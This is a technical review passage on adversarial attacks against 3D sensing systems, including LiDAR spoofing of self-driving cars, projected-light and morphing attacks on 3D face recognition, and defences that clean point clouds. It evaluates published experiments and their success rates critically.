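The attacker can draw a chosen shape only by predicting when the sensor will fire. Sato and colleagues studied nine sensors and found that an attacker could do this only on the VLP-16. Another older model fires two lasers at once, so false points appear in pairs at the same distance. Most newer models randomize their pulse timing, and one sends coded pulses. These features make spoofing harder, although manufacturers added them mainly to prevent interference between neighbouring LiDARs.

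With random timing, a false point still appears on its beam but at an unpredictable distance. The typical error ranged from 1.5 m to 110 m, depending on the sensor. Sato and colleagues applied these errors to simulated false cars and tested five detectors trained on KITTI. Without random timing, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases. With it, the averages were between 16% and 34%. The training data made an even larger difference, as the results for PointPillars show:

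| Training data | Success without random timing | Average success with random timing |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |

The versions trained on nuScenes and Lyft, two other collections of street scans, could detect a car from as few as ten points, so it is easy to fool them with false cars but harder to hide real ones from them. In the removal tests, the ranking was roughly reversed, with the Waymo and Apollo versions among the more vulnerable.

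Sato and colleagues recommend making the timing as random as possible, but their results do not clearly support this. The attack on PointPillars trained on KITTI succeeded in 2% of cases with the smallest timing errors and 60% with the largest. This may be partly because the criterion for success was loose, counting any detection that overlapped the intended position.

The sensor with coded pulses sends two pulses in quick succession and apparently checks the interval between them. This blocked most false signals, although 113 points still got through by chance. That is enough for injection, because reducing a false car to 100 random points lowered the success rate by only about 3% on average.

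Coding works much better against removal attacks. In Sato and colleagues' removal attack, a rapid stream of pulses scatters the points of a real object to random distances. If the sensor rejects most of these pulses, the object keeps most of its points and the detector can still find it. In a driving simulation with Apollo, a car approached a stationary one at 40 km/h. With each of the three uncoded sensors, including one with random timing, the car crashed in all ten trials when the attack began at least 18 m before the obstacle. With the coded sensor, it did not crash at any distance tested.

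The attack still hid objects from the coded sensor's detector in up to 32% of single scans. The tracker probably bridged these gaps, so single-scan success rates can overstate the danger. They could also understate it for the sensor with random timing. Random timing lowered single-scan success by 35% on average, but the simulated car crashed just as reliably.

More complex codes would be harder to defeat, but eye safety limits the total laser power. If a sensor divides this power among N pulses per measurement, its range falls to roughly 1/√N of the original, so using four pulses instead of one would halve the range.

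### Tests at driving speed

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues surveyed earlier physical tests and found that the target vehicle moved at no more than 5 km/h. They attacked a car travelling at up to 60 km/h on a private road, from as far as 110 m away. The car had a newer sensor with random timing. Their removal attack hid a pedestrian standing beside the lane at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 m away, which they give as the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding the driver's or computer's reaction time.

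They also developed a removal attack that uses partial knowledge of the scan timing to target sensors with coded pulses. In stationary tests, it removed 96% of the points in the target area on one such sensor and all of them on another. The older attack removed at most about 20%. The protection that had prevented every crash in the simulation is therefore weaker than it seemed.

At 60 km/h, the new attack succeeded in every case at distances above 40 m, but in only 50% of cases between 20 and 30 m. Many of the apparent successes between 20 and 30 m may be ordinary misses, because the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at this distance without an attack. With the first sensor, the detector found the pedestrian every time at this distance without an attack, so its results do not have this problem.

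Sato and colleagues attacked a moving self-driving vehicle running the open-source system Autoware. Normally, the vehicle stopped 7 m before an inflatable car. During the removal attack, it hit the inflatable car at up to 5 km/h. In the injection test, the vehicle was travelling at 15 km/h when it stopped in front of a false wall, and it stayed there for as long as the attack continued.

These tests are good evidence that false light signals can change a real vehicle's behaviour. They are weaker evidence about adversarial examples, because the vehicle detected obstacles by grouping nearby points, without a neural network, and any sufficiently dense group could count as an obstacle. The vehicle also had an older sensor with predictable timing, and nobody tested an autonomous vehicle at 60 km/h. Commercial robotaxis may have other sensors and defences that the researchers could not examine.

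### Building the object

An attack with a physical object is closer to the generative attacks, because people can see the object and judge what it is. The attacker doesn't have to aim a laser or synchronise with the sensor, but controls only the object's shape and position.

*Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced LiDAR-Adv, which optimises an object's shape so that Apollo fails to detect it. The method simulates the object at many positions and orientations during the search so that the attack works from different viewpoints. The researchers 3D-printed one of the objects and drove past it with a LiDAR sensor. Apollo did not detect it in any of 36 scans, while it detected an ordinary box in 12 of 18.

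The box is a useful control because it shows that Apollo missed a plain object a third of the time. The difference is still large, but successive scans from a moving car are very similar, so 36 scans are much weaker evidence than 36 separate trials. The cars also passed the two objects at different speeds. The reported test ends with Apollo's detection output, so it does not show whether a car would have braked.

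*Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020) describes an optimised shape that makes a detector miss a whole car when placed on its roof. The method converts the shape into simulated LiDAR points, adds them to a scan of the car, and adjusts the shape to lower the detector's confidence. The shape doesn't have to belong to any class, as long as the car below it remains a car. The paper points out that this kind of error could happen without an attacker, because people carry furniture and sports equipment on car roofs.

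The survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) gives an 80% success rate for what is apparently this attack. Simulated points are better than arbitrary coordinates because they follow the sensor's geometry, but they do not fully replace a test with a real object.

An attacker can also deceive a LiDAR sensor with a mirror instead of a laser. A flat mirror redirects the sensor's beam, but the sensor still places the point along the beam's original line. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) tested this attack in real-world driving with one family of rotating sensors, in clear, dry weather and at low speed, so it is uncertain how the attack would work in rain or on a motorway.

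None of these studies took a shape from a generative model, scanned it with a real sensor and tested whether it changed a vehicle's decision. The false wall changed a real vehicle's decision, but it was a simple pattern. LiDAR-Adv scanned a printed object with a real sensor, but it optimised the object's shape directly and tested only detection. The results discussed earlier for AdvGCGAN, 3DAdvDiff and NoPain all come from digital point clouds.

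Using one of these adversarial point clouds on the road would take several steps, each of which could undo the attack. The attacker would have to turn the points into a solid surface and build it. The sensor would then record perhaps 40 new points on one side of the object, and these would change as the car moved. Generating LiDAR range images instead would avoid part of the problem, but the attacker would still need an object that produces the right scan from every position along the road.

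### Agreement with other sensors

When an attack makes LiDAR detect a false wall or miss a pedestrian, a camera still shows the real scene. Comparing the sensors should expose many attacks, but the vehicle must still decide which sensor to trust. After their road tests, Sato and colleagues conclude that combining cameras, radar and LiDAR can help but is far from sufficient, because highly automated vehicles rely heavily on LiDAR and the other sensors have weaknesses too. Their Autoware vehicle apparently used only LiDAR to detect obstacles, so the test does not measure how much a camera would have helped.

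*SoK* (2025), an overview of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces how each attack could lead to an accident. A removal attack can cause a collision only if LiDAR dominates the combined sensor result and the attack continues with little interruption while the obstacle is close. An injection attack may need less time, since a few false scans can make a car brake hard.

The vehicle could also respond to the attack itself. Sato and colleagues say that the random scatter caused by their removal attacks should be easy to notice, and suggest that the vehicle then slow down. Recovering the hidden objects is harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) argues that the finished point cloud contains too little information to recover them, because false and real points look alike. Its method therefore uses the full light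 signal that the sensor received, before it was reduced to points.

Some attacks target the vehicle's estimate of its own position, which it gets by matching successive scans. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) inject changing patterns that disturb this matching even in cities and buildings, which have many real features to compare. Their defence checks the resulting position estimate against readings from the vehicle's inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and are not affected by a laser aimed at the LiDAR. They report that it detects the attack accurately and reduces the position error.

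## 3D face recognition

Dai and colleagues name face recognition as one reason to study attacks like AdvGCGAN, but they tested AdvGCGAN on objects such as chairs. In some ways a face scanner is an easier target than a vehicle. The user stands close to the sensor and holds fairly still, and a scan contains thousands of points, compared with perhaps 40 for a chair seen by LiDAR. But the attacker has to fool a system that distinguishes individual people, whose faces have nearly the same shape.

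### Measuring a face with striped light

A structured-light camera measures depth by projecting a known pattern onto the face and photographing it from a slightly different position. How far the pattern shifts sideways in the photograph depends on the skin's distance, so the system can calculate the depth at each pixel. *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives Apple's FaceID as an example of a product that uses this method. Other depth cameras time the return of light, as LiDAR does, or compare the views of two cameras.

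One common method projects N striped images in turn and moves the stripes by 1/N of their spacing each time. The brightness Iₙ of a pixel in image n then gives its phase φ, which is its position within a stripe:

tan φ = ( sum of Iₙ · sin(2πn/N) ) / ( sum of Iₙ · cos(2πn/N) )

If a pixel has brightness values of 150, 150, 50 and 50 in the four images, both sums are 100 and the phase is 45 degrees, so the pixel lies an eighth of the way through its stripe. The phase repeats in every stripe, so the system also projects a code that numbers the stripes. Newer systems use a neural network to estimate the phase from a single striped image.

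### Matching a scan to a person

A network converts the scan into a feature vector. When a user enrols, the system stores this vector as a template. At each later attempt, it compares the new scan x with the template t, often using the cosine similarity:

s = f(x) · t / ( ‖f(x)‖ · ‖t‖ )

The system accepts the user if s is above a threshold. As *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf, 2022) describes, a higher threshold lowers the false acceptance rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. It also raises the false rejection rate, the share of comparisons between two scans of the same person that the system wrongly rejects.

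*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2024) distinguishes two goals. In a dodging attack, the attacker tries to avoid being recognised. In an impersonation attack, they try to be recognised as a particular other person. Suppose the system declares a match when similarity is above 0.6, and Anna's scan has a similarity of 0.8 to her own template and 0.2 to Ben's. To dodge, she has to lower the similarity to her own template below 0.6. To unlock Ben's phone, she has to raise the similarity to his template above 0.6, which is usually harder because it is a targeted attack. Dodging would not unlock the phone, but it could get her past a camera that searches for known faces.

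### Changing the light on a face

Li and colleagues attacked structured-light scanners by changing the light that falls on the face. One version alters the scanner's own stripes, which requires control of its projector. The other uses an additional projector to add a faint pattern, which is more realistic for an outsider. It targets systems that need only one striped image. If a system used several images, a constant extra pattern would add the same brightness to each and cancel out of both sums in the phase formula.

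Both versions change the phase, which moves points in depth. In the first version, Li and colleagues let points move only along the camera's line of sight, much as false LiDAR points can move only along a beam. The points can end up in the air in front of the face, where a 3D-printed attachment could not easily place them. The search has white-box access to the recognition network. It simulates how skin reflects the light, tries random head movements, and penalises visible changes, especially near the centre of the face.

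The targets were classifiers trained on scans from three face collections plus ten people whom Li and colleagues scanned themselves. These are the simulated success rates:

| Face classifier | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 95% | 62% |
| PointNet++, one neighbourhood size | 93% | 37% |
| PointNet++, several neighbourhood sizes | 99% | 26% |
| DGCNN | 96% | 55% |
| CurveNet | 97% | 57% |

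Impersonation succeeded in 47% of cases on average, only slightly more than the 44% for the point-adding or point-shifting methods of Xiang and colleagues in the same comparison. The main improvement was in the size of the change, as the average distance between the altered and original faces in impersonation was 46% smaller than with those methods. Li and colleagues also applied the method to FR3DNet, a network that uses depth images, but their tables give no success rates for that network.

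In the physical test, Li and colleagues projected patterns onto ten people about 1.5 m from a scanner the team had built. Dodging succeeded in 90% of cases and impersonation in 40%. If each person counts once, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 55% to 100% for dodging (nine successes) and 12% to 74% for impersonation (four successes).

The attack transferred moderately well. Dodging patterns made for one classifier misled another in 17% to 54% of cases, averaging 32%, compared with 18% for an ordinary perturbation. The published transfer results do not cover impersonation, which would matter more for unlocking a device.

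Li and colleagues conclude that their attack can deceive real-world systems, but they tested it with their own scanner and on classifiers that always pick one of a set of known people. A verification system can instead reject a face that doesn't resemble any template closely enough. They did require the wrong person to outscore the others by a wide margin, which makes a high similarity score more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

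In 3D face recognition, the true label is the identity of the person being scanned, so it stays the same however much the point cloud changes. *Face De-Identification*, a 2026 survey, treats what is apparently the same method as a way to protect privacy, so a person who evades recognition is not necessarily a criminal.

### Keeping the points on the skin

In a digital attack, there is no person in front of a scanner to establish the correct label, so the attack has to preserve the face itself. In *ε-Mesh Attack*, Cengiz, Gülşen and colleagues (2024) studied this problem for networks that recognise facial expressions and found that ordinary perturbations deform faces. One version pushed points off the skin, and another moved points into the opening of the mouth. Even a small deformation can turn one expression into another.

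Their attack uses a mesh, a surface made of small triangles, and starts with one point at the centre of each triangle. At each step, it calculates the direction g that most increases the classifier's error and removes the part that points away from the surface:

g′ = g − ( (g · n) / (n · n) ) · n

Here n is the direction perpendicular to the triangle. If the point would still leave its triangle, the attack moves it back, either towards the centre until it meets an edge or to the nearest position in the triangle. ε, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the permitted area. Topo-ADV also removes movement away from the surface, but its points can slide past an edge. ε-Mesh keeps every point on the original face, so the result is close to a second sample of the same surface.

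With the nearest-position version and white-box access, accuracy fell almost to zero:

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoMA | DGCNN | 79.2% | 0.8% |
| CoMA | PointNet | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Bosphorus | DGCNN | 69.0% | 0.0% |
| Bosphorus | PointNet | 60.7% | 7.1% |
| FaceWarehouse | DGCNN | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| FaceWarehouse | PointNet | 89.0% | 1.7% |

Cengiz and colleagues report that the attack confuses DGCNN 99.72% of the time and PointNet 97.06%. These figures are the average error rates after the attack, so they include faces that the networks already misclassified without it. The average error rates before the attack were 17.6% for DGCNN and 26.2% for PointNet, so the attack raised them by about 82 and 71 percentage points.

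The CoMA test set has only 120 meshes from two people, with five neighbouring frames per expression. Bosphorus has no meshes, so Cengiz and colleagues had to estimate the surface. They suspect that errors in this estimate explain why PointNet was more robust to the attack on this dataset. They call the deformations indistinguishable but report no test with human judges. The attack is also purely digital, since someone in front of a depth camera could not choose where on each tiny patch of skin the camera measures.

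### When the label is a person

A generator can vary a chair's height, back and legs because any chair fits the label "chair". In face recognition, the label is a specific person, such as Anna, so similar changes to a generated face can make it someone else's.

Even an attack that stays within the limits used for objects can change a face so much that its original label is no longer correct. If a face with a radius of 10 cm is scaled to fill the usual sphere of radius 1, the limit of 0.16 that Dai and Xiao used would let each coordinate of every point change by 1.6 cm. A change of that size to the nose or chin might make the face unrecognisable as the same person.

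Blending makes the problem worse. Singh and Ramachandra (2022), in *3D Face Morphing Attacks*, combined scans of two people into one face, called a morph. They aligned the eyes, nose and other landmarks and then averaged the depth maps D₁ and D₂:

D = 0.5 · D₁ + 0.5 · D₂

Each morph, which combines two people's faces, was enrolled as a template and compared with new scans of both people. At a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, 81.7% of morphs matched both people with the LED3D recognition network, and 95.7% did with PointNet++. When every attempt by both people had to succeed, the rates were 54.0% and 80.5%. *3D Face Morphing Attack Generation using Non-Rigid Registration* (2024) aligned the point clouds directly and reported a score of 97.9% on a related measure, for 388 morphs made from 200 people.

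An equal mixture of Anna's and Ben's faces has no obvious true label, and a system that matches it to both may be detecting a real resemblance. The same problem would arise if an attacker used NoPain on faces, because a change of label from "Anna" to "Ben" might be reasonable for a mixed face.

Human judges may not be able to settle such cases. Singh and Ramachandra asked 36 people whether faces were genuine or morphed and let them rotate the 3D models. The participants correctly classified 42.5% of the genuine 3D faces and 51.9% of the morphs, no better than guessing. They were not asked to identify the faces, so the study does not measure how well people recognise identity in a scan.

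A generator like AdvGCGAN would also need many examples of each label. AdvGCGAN learned from 3,746 chairs, while Bosphorus has about 44 scans per person (4,666 scans of 105 people). One way around this is to start from an existing face and leave its geometry alone. *3D FaceShell* (Bondurant, Das and colleagues, 2026) does this with photorealistic 3D avatars. It freezes the original face and adds a thin shell of coloured, partly transparent blobs, which changes what vision-language models infer about attributes such as age. The method preserves identity well by design, but it needs a real person's avatar and does not target face recognition.

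### Generated faces that match many people

Impersonation makes the label problem easier in one respect. The system must accept the generated face as Ben's when it isn't, but the face doesn't have to be Anna's or any other real person's.

Friedlander and colleagues searched for "master faces", each of which matches as many people as possible. An image generator turns a random vector z into a picture of a face, and a second network estimates its 3D shape. The search looks for the z that maximises

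number of people x in the dataset for whom the system accepts G(z) as x

Here G covers both the image generator and the 3D reconstruction. The search does not start from a real face, but it uses an enrolled scan of each person to count matches. It is close to a from-scratch attack on 3D face recognition, although the recognition networks received depth images rather than point clouds.

Friedlander and colleagues tested two networks on 116 people. Up to nine master faces together matched 40% to 50% of them, and one face alone matched more than 32%, or at least 37 people. A face can belong to at most one person, so at least 36 of that face's matches are wrong, and no human has to judge them.

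The threshold was quite loose, however. Friedlander and colleagues set it so that false acceptances and false rejections were equally common, at 3.6% for one network and 0.9% for the other. If nine ordinary faces each had an independent 3.6% chance of matching a given person, at least one would match 28% of the time, compared with 8% if each had a 0.9% chance. The search clearly found faces that match unusually many people, but the loose threshold alone may account for part of their coverage on the first network.

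A set of faces would probably match fewer people in a stricter system. In the 2D experiments, with a false acceptance rate of about 0.1%, nine faces matched 44% to 64% of people with three older networks but only 6% to 9% with three newer ones. The 3D coverage was also measured on the same people used to find the faces. This may matter less, since the best 2D master face for one network matched 22.4% of the people used in the search and 21.6% of new ones.

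Faces generated from a random vector can fool 3D recognition networks in a digital test. These results do not establish whether a physical copy would fool a depth camera, or whether a generator can produce a chosen person's face that the system fails to recognise.

### Liveness checks

Face recognition estimates whose face is in a scan, while a liveness check tests whether the scan comes from a living person who is present rather than from a photograph, screen or mask. *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) uses the term "presentation attack" for attempts to fool a system with such physical copies. Measuring depth helps detect a flat photograph, but a mask also has depth, so a system may also check for movement or for the way skin reflects light.

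A face can pass either the template match or the liveness check and fail the other. A good mask of Ben may match his template but fail the liveness check, while Anna's own face passes the liveness check but does not match his template. An attacker using a generated face must make a physical copy that passes both checks. The master-face experiments did not include the liveness check, because the depth data went directly to the recognition networks.

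In their experiments, Li and colleagues projected light onto a living face, so a check designed to detect masks might not stop the attack, though a check for unexpected light might. Their main paper reports no test of either check.

Some attacks that add a pattern or object to a real face have been tested against commercial liveness checks. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) reports that patches designed with a 3D simulation passed a commercial check more reliably than earlier patches. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (Yang et al., 2023) tests textured 3D shapes on four commercial anti-spoofing services, two phones and two access-control systems, and reports weaknesses in several commercial services. Both attacks can use colour as well as shape, so they are weak evidence of what changing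 the shape alone could do.

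## Defences that clean the input

A cleaning step deletes, adds or moves points in a cloud to try to remove an attack before the cloud reaches the classifier. It can go in front of any trained classifier without retraining, but it also alters ordinary clouds, which can reduce accuracy. Each cleaning method relies on an assumption about how an attacked cloud differs from a real one. Most of these assumptions come from bounded attacks, which perturb a real cloud.

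### Deleting random or isolated points

Simple random sampling (SRS) deletes points at random. Dai and colleagues dropped 20% of the points in their tests of AdvGCGAN, and Zhao and colleagues dropped 500 of 2,048 in tests of their diffusion attack. The defence is based on the assumption that an attack needs a precise arrangement of points but recognising the object does not. If an attack needed ten particular points and SRS dropped 20% of the cloud, the probability that all ten would survive is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A chair would still be recognisable, because hundreds of other points lie on the same surfaces.

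Statistical outlier removal (SOR) deletes points that are far from their neighbours. For each point i, it calculates dᵢ, the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours. It then takes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of these values over the whole cloud and deletes every point for which

dᵢ > μ + α · σ

Zhao and colleagues used k = 2 and α = 1.1.

Suppose a cloud has six points. Five have a mean neighbour distance of 0.10, and the sixth, which lies off the object, has a mean neighbour distance of 0.40. These six values have a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the cutoff is about 0.27. Statistical outlier removal (SOR) deletes the sixth point and keeps the others. In an evenly spaced generated cloud, all six values might be 0.10. The standard deviation would then be zero and the cutoff 0.10. No point exceeds that cutoff, so SOR would keep the whole cloud, whatever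 object it shows.

SOR can also fail when there are too many stray points. If three of the six points had a value of 0.40, the mean would be 0.25, the standard deviation 0.15 and the cutoff 0.415, so SOR would keep all three. It may also miss stray points that lie close together. With k = 2, three neighbouring points floating beside a chair each have two near neighbours, so SOR keeps them along with the points on the chair.

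### Rebuilding the surface

SOR makes the cloud sparser, so *DUP-Net* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) follows it with an upsampling network, trained to make sparse clouds denser. This defence relies on the attacker's points sticking out from the surface and the remaining points still showing where the surface is. In front of PointNet, DUP-Net eliminated 83.8% of point-shifting attacks and 50.0% of attacks that add points under the Hausdorff distance. It eliminated only 9.0% of attacks that delete 200 important points, probably because an upsampler has few points to work from where part of the object is missing.

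IF-Defense, which Naderi and Bajić describe in their survey, also starts with SOR. A separate network, called an implicit function, then estimates whether any given position in space is inside the object. The estimated surface is where the network's output changes from inside to outside. IF-Defense then moves the points to lower two losses. One pulls them towards the estimated surface, and the other pushes each point away from its nearest neighbours. This produces a smooth, almost evenly spaced cloud.

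IF-Defense works only if the attacked cloud still implies the right surface. In *Ada3Diff*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) found that it does well on slight distortions but poorly on large ones, where the points no longer form a continuous surface. In one example, it rebuilt a vase with a double surface. They also point out that a classifier can still mislabel a dense, even cloud. A good generator already produces smooth, even clouds, so IF-Defense should have little to correct in them.

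### Adding noise and removing it again

Diffusion purification defends a classifier with the same kind of model that 3DAdvDiff uses to attack one. The defender adds a few steps of noise to the incoming cloud, and a diffusion model trained on real objects then runs the same number of reverse steps to remove it. The noise masks the attacker's small shifts, and the reverse steps replace them with detail typical of the training data. The defender doesn't need a rule about stray points or smooth surfaces, but has to assume that the attack moved the cloud only a short distance away from real data. The defender also has to choose enough steps to remove the perturbation, but not so many that the noise erases the object itself.

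*PointDP* (Sun, Nie and colleagues, 2022) adds noise to the incoming cloud, using 10 of its model's 200 noise steps, and then restores the shape. The model also receives a latent code of the incoming cloud, which indicates what kind of shape to restore. Sun and colleagues tested six classifiers on ModelNet40 against bounded attacks, such as shifts of up to 0.05 per coordinate. Average accuracy on attacked clouds was about 76%. Purification lowered accuracy on unattacked clouds from 92.5% to 87.5%.

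In the same tests, IF-Defense was about 13 points less accurate on attacked clouds and reportedly about five points more accurate on unattacked ones. The second difference is doubtful because one row of IF-Defense's accuracies on unattacked clouds is identical to the row for undefended classifiers. Zhang and colleagues measured a loss of 5.6 points for IF-Defense with the classifier CurveNet.

Ada3Diff, by Zhang and colleagues, adjusts the noise level for each cloud. It fits a plane to the neighbourhood of every point, measures the point's distance from that plane, and averages the distances. A roughened surface gives a high average. The defender divides the range of averages found in clean data into four bands and assigns a noise level to each, up to 20 steps. The whole procedure runs four times.

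The next table gives CurveNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 after cleaning. The attackers had white-box access to CurveNet but did not account for the cleaning. The point-shifting attack, AdvPC and AOF could move each coordinate by at most 0.18. AOF changes the coarse shape more than the fine detail.

| Cleaning | Unattacked | Point shifting | AdvPC | AOF | 200 points deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
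| None | 92.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 75.2% |
| SRS | 86.8% | 84.9% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 57.7% |
| SOR | 91.0% | 88.1% | 16.9% | 8.3% | 78.8% |
| DUP-Net | 88.8% | 88.0% | 49.4% | 31.6% | 74.2% |
| IF-Defense | 86.7% | 86.6% | 62.3% | 47.3% | 77.6% |
| Ada3Diff | 88.4% | 87.7% | 85.9% | 85.4% | 78.1% |

All five methods undo the point-shifting attack almost completely. The attack's clouds have an average Chamfer distance of only 0.00006 from the originals, compared with 0.0017 for AdvPC and 0.0021 for AOF. Against these larger changes, the two filters fail and only Ada3Diff keeps its accuracy. Diffusion in general accounts for most of this result, since a version of Ada3Diff that added the same amount of noise to every cloud scored only 0.5 to 3.1 points lower in the main comparison. No method restores much of what an attacker deletes, and SRS worsens the loss by deleting more points.

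### Success rates after cleaning

The papers on generative attacks report success rates, so a high value in the next table means that the attack often still worked after the input was cleaned. AdvGCGAN is listed once for each of the three classifiers it was trained against. The 3DAdvDiff clouds were generated with one or three surrogates, and the NoPain clouds with the diffusion decoder. The last two rows show Zhao and colleagues' diffusion attack, which uses a distance penalty.

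| Attack | Data | Classifier | No defence | SRS | SOR | DUP-Net | IF-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGCGAN | ShapeNet chairs | PointNet | 94.34% | 82.83% | 81.07% | – | – |
| AdvGCGAN | ShapeNet chairs | PointNet++ | 99.97% | 95.96% | 35.39% | – | – |
| AdvGCGAN | ShapeNet chairs | DGCNN | 98.58% | 96.95% | 99.97% | – | – |
| 3DAdvDiff, one surrogate | ShapeNet | PointNet | 99.9% | 82.2% | 9.9% | 9.6% | 30.0% |
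| 3DAdvDiff, three surrogates | ShapeNet | PointNet | 99.9% | 85.9% | 49.1% | 36.9% | 22.5% |
| 3DAdvDiff, one surrogate | ModelNet40 | PointNet | 99.9% | 95.6% | 90.5% | 88.3% | 52.1% |
| 3DAdvDiff, three surrogates | ModelNet40 | PointNet | 99.9% | 98.7% | 96.0% | 95.4% | 43.7% |
| NoPain | Apparently ModelNet40 | PointNet | 100% | 98.4% | 90.7% | 85.0% | 70.0% |
| NoPain | Apparently ModelNet40 | DGCNN | 88.7% | 87.9% | 82.8% | 74.2% | 52.4% |
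| Diffusion with distance penalty | ModelNet40 | PointNet | 94.2% | 90.4% | 93.1% | – | – |
| Diffusion with distance penalty | ModelNet40 | PointNet++ | 86.0% | 85.0% | 84.7% | – | – |

Differences between papers in this table are weak evidence of which attack is best, because the data, classifier training and filter settings vary. For example, Dai and Xiao tested kNN-Adv, a bounded attack that penalises stray points, on PointNet with SRS in front, and measured a success rate of 4.0% on ShapeNet and 94.5% on ModelNet40. Zhang and colleagues tested it on CurveNet with SRS in front and measured an error rate of 17.4% on ModelNet40, most of which probably came from ordinary mistakes.

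### Why many generated clouds survive

SRS does little against any of the generative attacks. On ShapeNet, it cut the success rates of six bounded attacks on PointNet to between 4% and 11%, but 3DAdvDiff still succeeded 82.2% of the time. This suggests that the errors come from the overall shape rather than from a few carefully placed points. The stronger version of 3DAdvDiff also averages its gradients over random subsamples, which Dai and Xiao say prepares it for random deletion, but the basic version does not do this and survives SRS almost as well.

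SOR, on the other hand, is effective against the basic version of 3DAdvDiff on ShapeNet. After it removes some points, PointNet assigns about 90% of the attack's clouds to their original class. Most of the misclassifications must therefore have depended on points that the filter treats as isolated, even though Dai and Xiao describe their shapes as smoother than those of other attacks. The result also suggests that most of the clouds probably still look like chairs, cars or aeroplanes, which partly answers the doubt about whether their original labels still apply.

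The version with three surrogates survives SOR in 49.1% of cases. Dai and Xiao attribute this to moving only the 200 most critical points at each step, but they report no test that separates the effect of this change from that of the additional surrogates.

On ModelNet40, SOR barely affects either version of the attack. The classifier may be part of the reason, since some bounded attacks also survive SOR there. kNN-Adv still succeeds in 85.4% of cases and PF-Attack in 77.3%, compared with 0.9% and 3.6% on ShapeNet. PointNet has far fewer training objects in ModelNet40, so it may be easier to mislead with changes that leave no isolated points. SOR still helps against simple attacks such as PGD, whose success rate drops to 17.6%.

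DUP-Net begins with SOR, and its results mostly follow SOR's. IF-Defense looks less effective than SOR against the basic version of 3DAdvDiff on ShapeNet, where the attack's success rate is 30.0% after IF-Defense and 9.9% after SOR. However, IF-Defense itself may cause many of these errors. The six bounded attacks work in different ways, yet all have success rates between 13.0% and 14.9% after IF-Defense, and much lower rates after SOR. Most likely, rebuilding the surface causes PointNet to mislabel about 13% of the clouds whatever the attack. The attack itself would then account for about 17 percentage points of the basic version's success rate and nine of the stronger version's.

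AdvGCGAN's results with PointNet fit the six-point example. Its generator learns to avoid stray points, and SOR lowers the success rate only from 94.34% to 81.07%. With an added loss term for even spacing, the success rate after SOR is 87.32%. PointNet++ is the exception. Its success rate after SOR is 35.39%, or 32.27% with the added term, probably because many of PointNet++'s errors depend on small irregularities that the filter removes.

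With DGCNN, SOR raises AdvGCGAN's success rate from 98.58% to 99.97%. DGCNN compares each point with its nearest neighbours, so deleting points changes these comparisons even where the shape stays the same. A filter can therefore add errors of its own, although the increase here is only about one cloud in seventy because the attack already succeeded on almost all of them.

Either filter lowers the success rate of the attack by Zhao and colleagues by at most five percentage points. They had already penalised outliers when making the clouds, so SOR has little to remove. In their tests, SOR made some very large bounded perturbations more successful. Clouds made with PGD on PointNet, with a limit of 0.32 per coordinate, misled PointConv in 61.2% of cases before the filter and 80% after it. When most points are out of place, SOR's cutoff rises, and it may delete some of the points that still show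 the object.

In Li and colleagues' tests, NoPain remains the most effective attack overall after the input is cleaned, but some bounded attacks come close or do better. When SOR cleans the input to PointNet, NoPain succeeds in 90.7% of cases, compared with 88.5% for AOF and 89.5% for SS-attack, which randomly scales or shears the cloud during its search. When DUP-Net cleans the input to DGCNN, two other bounded attacks succeed more often than NoPain, at 82.6% and 87.5% compared with 74.2%.

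The bounded attacks may have had more access to the target classifier in this comparison. AdvPC misled undefended PointNet in 13.0% of cases when it used PointNet++ as the surrogate, but it misled PointNet with SRS in 89.5%. A filter is unlikely to cause such an increase, so Li and colleagues probably generated the clouds for the defence test directly on the target classifier. NoPain did about as well as the best bounded attack without that access.

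An attack can survive the filters without generating an object from scratch. In Dai and colleagues' comparison, SOR lowers the success rate of LG-GAN, which deforms a real cloud, only from 77.57% to 76.54%, but lowers that of the point-shifting attack from 100% to 0.31%. Survival depends more on whether the attack changes the shape smoothly and by a large amount or leaves small irregularities that a filter can find.

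The lack of human labels also affects these rates. If a mixture labelled "stool" now looks like a lamp, no cleaning method should make the classifier answer "stool", but the attack still counts as a success. Such cases could inflate the 70.0% success rate that NoPain keeps after IF-Defense.

### Purifying a shape that is already plausible

The experiments with PointDP and Ada3Diff use attacks that alter a real point cloud, and the cleaning tests of the four generative attacks do not include diffusion purification. These results are therefore only indirect evidence of how purification would affect a generated point cloud. Any further prediction has to be inferred from how purification works.

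Purification pulls its input towards the diffusion model's training data. A point cloud with small unnatural shifts lies just outside that data, so purification can restore the original. A realistic generated chair may already lie within the training data, in which case purification would return nearly the same chair and the classifier would probably make the same mistake.

Ada3Diff depends closely on a bound. Zhang and colleagues set the maximum noise above the largest shift they expect from an attacker, which is 0.18 per coordinate in their tests. An unbounded attack has no such limit. Their distortion estimate could weaken the defence further, because a generated chair with smooth surfaces would get a low score and therefore little noise.

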